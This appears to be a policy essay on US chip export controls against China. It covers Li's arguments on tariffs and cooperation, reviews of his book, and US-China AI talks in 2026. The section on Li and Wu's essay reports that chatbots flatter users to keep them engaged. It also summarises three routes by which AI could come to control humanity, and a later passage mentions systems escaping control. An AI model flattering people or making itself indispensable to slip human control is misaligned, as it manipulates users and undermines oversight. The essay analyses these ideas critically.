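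The shortage of chips strengthens their case. Nvidia said in August 2026 that it could not get all the supplies it needed. While Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip it is barred from selling to Alibaba goes to another buyer, and its revenue hardly changes. That would change if spending on AI fell. Nvidia would then want its Chinese customers back, but many might have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips.

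Li's emphasis on users holds up better here than ITIF's emphasis on revenue. Developers write and tune their programs for particular chips, and the work they publish makes those chips more useful to others. Nvidia warns investors that demand for its products could fall if developers run open-source AI on competitors' hardware. DeepSeek's V4, which anyone can download, already runs on Huawei's chips. A loss of developers would take years to show up in Nvidia's sales, so its record revenue in 2026 does not rule out such a loss.

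In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) takes a position between the two camps. He argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that the US government should combine targeted restrictions with steady investment in innovation at home.

### What the lead is worth

The value of a delay depends on what the United States can do with the time. Rhodium Group connects this to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe that AI may soon do this without human help and that the United States has a short time to use its lead in computing power. If they are right, the delay is worth losing some customers. Huang and others expect AI to keep developing normally. In that case, it matters more whose chips the world is using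 in ten years.

Rhodium compares two scenarios for American policy, one permissive and one strict. In the permissive one, Chinese firms rent computing power from the big American cloud companies. This would address much of Li's complaint, because the users would keep working with American technology and paying American firms for it. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), unregulated renting also lets the US government observe what Chinese companies are doing and gives them access it could withhold later. But the American lead would be smaller. The United States would have at most seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027, compared with twelve times under strict controls.

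Strict controls would more than triple the American lead by 2030 if Chinese factories expand slowly, but the gain would be much smaller if they expand fast. The gain in 2027, which is when supporters of strict controls think a lead matters most, depends less on Chinese production.

Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two is more likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. Beijing would keep pursuing self-reliance. American companies would then lose Chinese users without the United States gaining the full lead in return, and Li's charge that Washington is harming itself would be hard to rebut.

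### Tariff walls and young industries

In the same talk, Li also said that tariffs might protect American industries such as carmaking in the short term, but that "hiding behind tariff walls kills the long-term drive to innovate". Tariffs raise the price of foreign cars, so domestic carmakers keep customers they would otherwise have to win with better or cheaper models. Li added that protectionism could hurt American consumers and firms. Chip toolmakers are one example, because they buy parts from abroad. Ni cites an April 2025 Reuters report of industry and government estimates that the new tariffs would cost American toolmakers more than $1 billion a year.

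By the same reasoning, Huawei should lose its drive too. American controls and Beijing's own orders protect it from competition more completely than a tariff would, because a tariff still lets customers pay extra for the better product.

The best reply is the infant-industry argument, that a young industry needs customers while it learns. This argument fits American carmakers poorly, because they have had a century to learn. Brookings cites bank cards as a Chinese precedent. In the early 2000s Beijing refused to let Visa and Mastercard handle domestic payments, although their networks were better than that of the local company, UnionPay. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not get its licence until 2020, and Visa was still waiting in June 2026. By then, Brookings says, UnionPay's network was fully equal to the foreign ones.

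Still, two decades is a long time for temporary protection. A card network is also easier to protect, because much of its value comes from the number of shops and cardholders that use it, and a government can secure those users by keeping competitors out. Huawei has to catch up with Nvidia, which brings out a new generation of chips every year. Huawei says its new architecture will match the performance of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031. Until Beijing lets Nvidia back in, the fairest test will be in countries where customers can buy from both companies. On the estimate that Feith cites, Huawei does not yet make enough chips to compete there on any significant scale.

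## Li's case for cooperation between the two countries and on AI

Li's objections to the controls are part of his wider view of how China and the United States should treat each other. He set out this view in *China's World View*, a book that grew out of a public debate in Toronto in 2011. At the debate, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, asked how many friends China could really claim and how many of its neighbours felt comfortable with its rise. Quillette's *Know Thine Enemy*, a critical review of the book, says the question dumbfounded Li, who thought China had worked hard to show its goodwill. He decided that foreigners feared China because they misunderstood it.

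### Respect before interests

Li's central claim is that China's rise threatens nobody. He argues that Chinese leaders are too busy with problems at home to want to run other countries. He also argues that they have no plans to export their system of government, because it grew out of Chinese history and culture and they know it would not work elsewhere. Law & Liberty's *A Friendly China?* explains that Li expects China to forgo conquest and prefer something like its old tributary system, in which neighbours showed it respect and it left them alone.

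He also rejects the "Thucydides trap", the theory that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war. The writer Derek Sivers, in his reading notes on *China’s World View*, records Li's reason, which is that the theory generalises from wars within Western civilisation. (Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is an obvious counterexample.)

Li calls Chinese diplomacy "respect-centred", meaning that Chinese leaders care more about recognition for their country and government than about material gains. For example, a project in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure and industrial parks abroad, may lose money but still earn China the respect of the host country's leaders. Li therefore advises foreigners to treat Chinese people with respect, because this makes them open to working together, while insults make them nationalistic. He thinks Donald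 Trump's biggest mistake in his first term was a lack of respect for the Chinese government, according to The Strategist's *Bookshelf* (2025).

If Li's theory is right, Howard Lutnick's remark about keeping China "addicted" to American technology did real damage and helps explain why Beijing turned against one of Nvidia's chips two months later. But Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei, and Li's theory is hard to test when a desire for respect and self-interest would both lead Beijing to the same decision.

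Li also believes that friendly competition between the two countries produces innovation in many fields, presumably for the same reason he wants American carmakers to face foreign competitors. But the book mentions Huawei's "spare tire" plan, under which the company prepared its own chips and operating systems in case the United States cut it off, so fear of exclusion evidently spurs innovation too. Li could still argue that exclusion helps a few companies catch up, while open competition does more for both countries over time.

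### What reviewers made of the book

Li wrote the book over about ten years, and parts of it were out of date when it appeared. In Noahpinion's *Chinasplaining will backfire*, the economics blogger Noah Smith points out that Li praises China's term limits for its top leader, although China abolished them for the presidency in 2018. Li also puts the fertility rate at 1.7 or 1.8 children per woman, while a Chinese government research institute puts it at 1.09, and he praises the stability of a property market that was already in crisis. The mistake about term limits does the most harm to his argument that foreigners can trust China's leaders because the system restrains them. To make that argument, Li has to describe the system as President Xi Jinping has remade it.

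His passages on Taiwan alarmed several reviewers. Li predicts that China and the United States will not go to war over the island, because China would win and the Americans are too sensible to try. Smith calls this a threat. Li also writes that the White House has assured Beijing for decades that Taiwan is part of China, but Washington acknowledges that this is Beijing's position without endorsing it. But according to Sivers's notes, Li still sees a good chance of a negotiated union in which Taiwan would keep its own armed forces.

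Vivek Thangam, in *Book Review*, criticizes Li for offering no serious analysis of Taiwan or of China's military worries, a large gap in a book meant to prevent war. Thangam works for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the chip controls, but the review gives only his own opinion.

Quillette's reviewer agrees with Li that China wants respect above all, but thinks this makes China more dangerous, because a government that craves recognition as a great power may fight for it. The reviewer expects China to try to humble the United States, most likely over Taiwan. The Strategist gives a smaller example, the economic sanctions China imposed on Australia after Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Li never mentions the episode.

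Smith's broadest objection is to the premise that Americans would feel better about China if they understood it. He thinks they would like its government less. He is probably right, but Li's stated aim was to prevent conflict, and understanding may be enough for that. Two governments that each know what the other will fight over are less likely to go to war by mistake, even if they detest each other. Smith calls the book very useful for anyone who cares about relations between the two countries. Thangam values its account of how the Communist Party gathers opinions without elections, and finds Li convincing on why Chinese leaders do not expect to export their system.

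### AI as a new species

In 2026 Li extended the idea of coexistence from countries to AI. He and Shuyu Wu, a research fellow at his centre at Tsinghua, wrote *A Grand Global Collaboration*, an essay in the journal Horizons. They argue that humanity has created a new species and must learn to live with it. In their view, people who ask which country will lead in AI, or how governments should regulate it, are treating it as a tool, when they should treat it as an emerging civilisation.

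Li and Wu support this with two claims. One is that AI agents, programs that pursue goals with some independence, are already conscious. They observe that ChatGPT and DeepSeek flatter users to keep them talking and sometimes refuse to answer to avoid causing harm. They take both behaviors as signs that the chatbots have objectives, and argue that "any entity acting on autonomous objectives possesses subjective awareness".

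This definition is much too broad. A chess program pursues an objective, and hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. Companies also train the flattery and the refusals into their models, as Li and Wu partly concede when they describe the agents' dispositions as "deliberately engineered".

Li and Wu also claim that AI agents now deal with one another as members of a society do. Some cooperate, some settle into separate niches, and others drive each other into arms races over data or users, though nobody designed these patterns. Their example, ChatGPT drawing on a paid database, is weak because it is just one company buying from another. But the general point is sound and does not require agents to be conscious. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes, although no one had designed them to cause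 a crash.

Li and Wu fear that AI will come to control humanity by making itself indispensable. They describe this happening in three ways:

- AI systems run power grids, air traffic control and water supplies so well that no human alternative remains.
- Armies and companies hand decisions to AI because slower competitors lose. People then merely ratify what the machine has chosen.
- AI systems select what people read and whom they meet online, and in this way shape their opinions without giving any orders.

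On the first of these, Li and Wu assert that grid operators in major economies no longer fully understand the systems they monitor, but they don't name a specific grid. The second is the most persuasive because it requires only competition and ordinary ambition. A commander who deliberates for hours cannot match one who responds in seconds, so even a cautious army has a reason to automate.

The essay never mentions chips or export controls, although Li had publicly criticised the American chip rules the year before. It comes closest in a passage on world order, where Li and Wu predict that a few states will decide which AI models everyone else may use, and that sovereignty will come to depend on "computational control". The American rules are the clearest existing case of one state deciding how much computing power another may have.

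He may have left them out to reach readers in both countries, but the essay is hardly neutral. Li and Wu trace the race for AI dominance to a Western philosophy of conquest and find the remedy in a Chinese philosophy of harmony, though their practical proposals do not depend on this account. Smith had already objected to a similar claim in Li's book, noting that China has invaded Vietnam and Korea many times.

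### A constitution for AI and a convention with it

Li and Wu first propose regular and open talks among all countries. They cite as a precedent the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union kept direct lines of communication open and eventually signed binding agreements on nuclear weapons.

Next they want a "Grand AI Constitution", which would set minimum safety requirements, limit the most dangerous kinds of autonomous AI and ban some technologies outright. Their reasoning is familiar from economics. A developer whose AI aggressively seeks users and resources gains an advantage, so the others have to build the same kind, and all of them may end up worse off than if none had. No developer can safely stop alone, so the limits would have to bind everyone.

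Li and Wu ask for "genuine enforcement mechanisms" but do not describe any. Computing power is probably the easiest thing for inspectors to check, because training a frontier model takes so many chips, but they would need to know where the chips are. The Chip Security Act now before Congress would give the US government some of that information, so the kind of treaty Li wants might well keep part of the system used to enforce the export controls.

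Their last proposal is a periodic "Human-AI Grand Convention", at which people would negotiate with AI as an equal. It is the only one that depends on AI having interests of its own. In practice, a company could retrain its model before the meeting, so whoever trains the AI delegates would largely decide their negotiating positions.

This position also puts Li at odds with his own government. Li and Wu prefer "mutual recognition" to "unilateral control". But when Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

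### Cooperation while the controls remain

Li and Wu never say in the essay that cooperation depends on ending the controls. They ask governments to set aside their disputes because, they argue, the danger from AI is greater than any of those disputes. An American official could take this as a reason for China to hold talks regardless of the chip rules, while a Chinese official could take it as a reason for Washington to drop the rules.

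Xi has connected the two subjects more openly. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that, in a speech at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for global cooperation on AI and condemned "overstretching" national security. Yet he has not held up talks over this complaint. In September a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was ready to continue its AI dialogue with the United States, and Xinhua's report of the statement contains no condition about chips.

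The official talks have all taken place while the export controls were in force. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, traces them to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and Wang (2026), in *Economists call for closer Sino-US AI cooperation*, reports the agreement two years later to start a new dialogue.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Chip controls around that time |
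|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | First governmental talks on the risks of AI | The limits of 2022 and 2023 were in force |
| November 2024, Biden and Xi | Humans must always control nuclear weapons | Washington added 140 organisations to the Entity List just over two weeks later |
| May 2026, Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to start a governmental dialogue on AI | Washington had approved H200 sales, but Nvidia had sold none |
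| September 2026, Trump and Xi in Washington | A channel for reporting AI incidents, and a further session of the dialogue by November | Bills to tighten the controls were before Congress |
| November 2026, Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans must take part in major military decisions, according to the US Treasury secretary | The rule on remote access took effect the same day |

So rivals can evidently agree on something while the controls remain, though what they have agreed so far costs neither side much. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

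The Shenzhen agreement is even vaguer. Our knowledge of it comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said afterwards that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's appeal for human control but no agreement on military AI. Nine days later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Bessent's wording would allow an officer to approve a machine's plan within seconds, which is the empty ratification that Li and Wu warn about.

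The governments have taken up only one of Li's proposals, the talks. In prepared remarks before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). That could eventually lead to common safety standards. But a binding constitution looks unlikely, because Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Li wants all countries in one framework, but China has founded its own AI cooperation organisation with 29 other countries, and the United States has formed a group on AI supply chains with Japan, Britain, India and others.

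Li's Cold War precedent is stronger than he makes it, because it also shows that rivals can cooperate while export controls are in force, which he does not discuss. From about 1950 to 1994, the Western allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. During those years, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and agreed to the first test ban treaty and the first limits on long-range missiles, without either having to give up its trade policy first.

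But the missile limits came only in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. China is still far behind in computing power. A ceiling on the most powerful AI could lock in that gap, so Beijing has reason to refuse one while it is behind. Washington also has reason to refuse while it leads. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent called American companies' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

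Sun, who also works at Tsinghua, suggests starting with smaller steps. The two countries could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the rule on nuclear weapons, and let scholars and retired officers work out where else AI should be off limits. They could also compare how they assess the risk that terrorists will use AI or that an advanced system will escape control. None of this would require Washington to lift any export controls, or either government to recognise AI as a civilisation.
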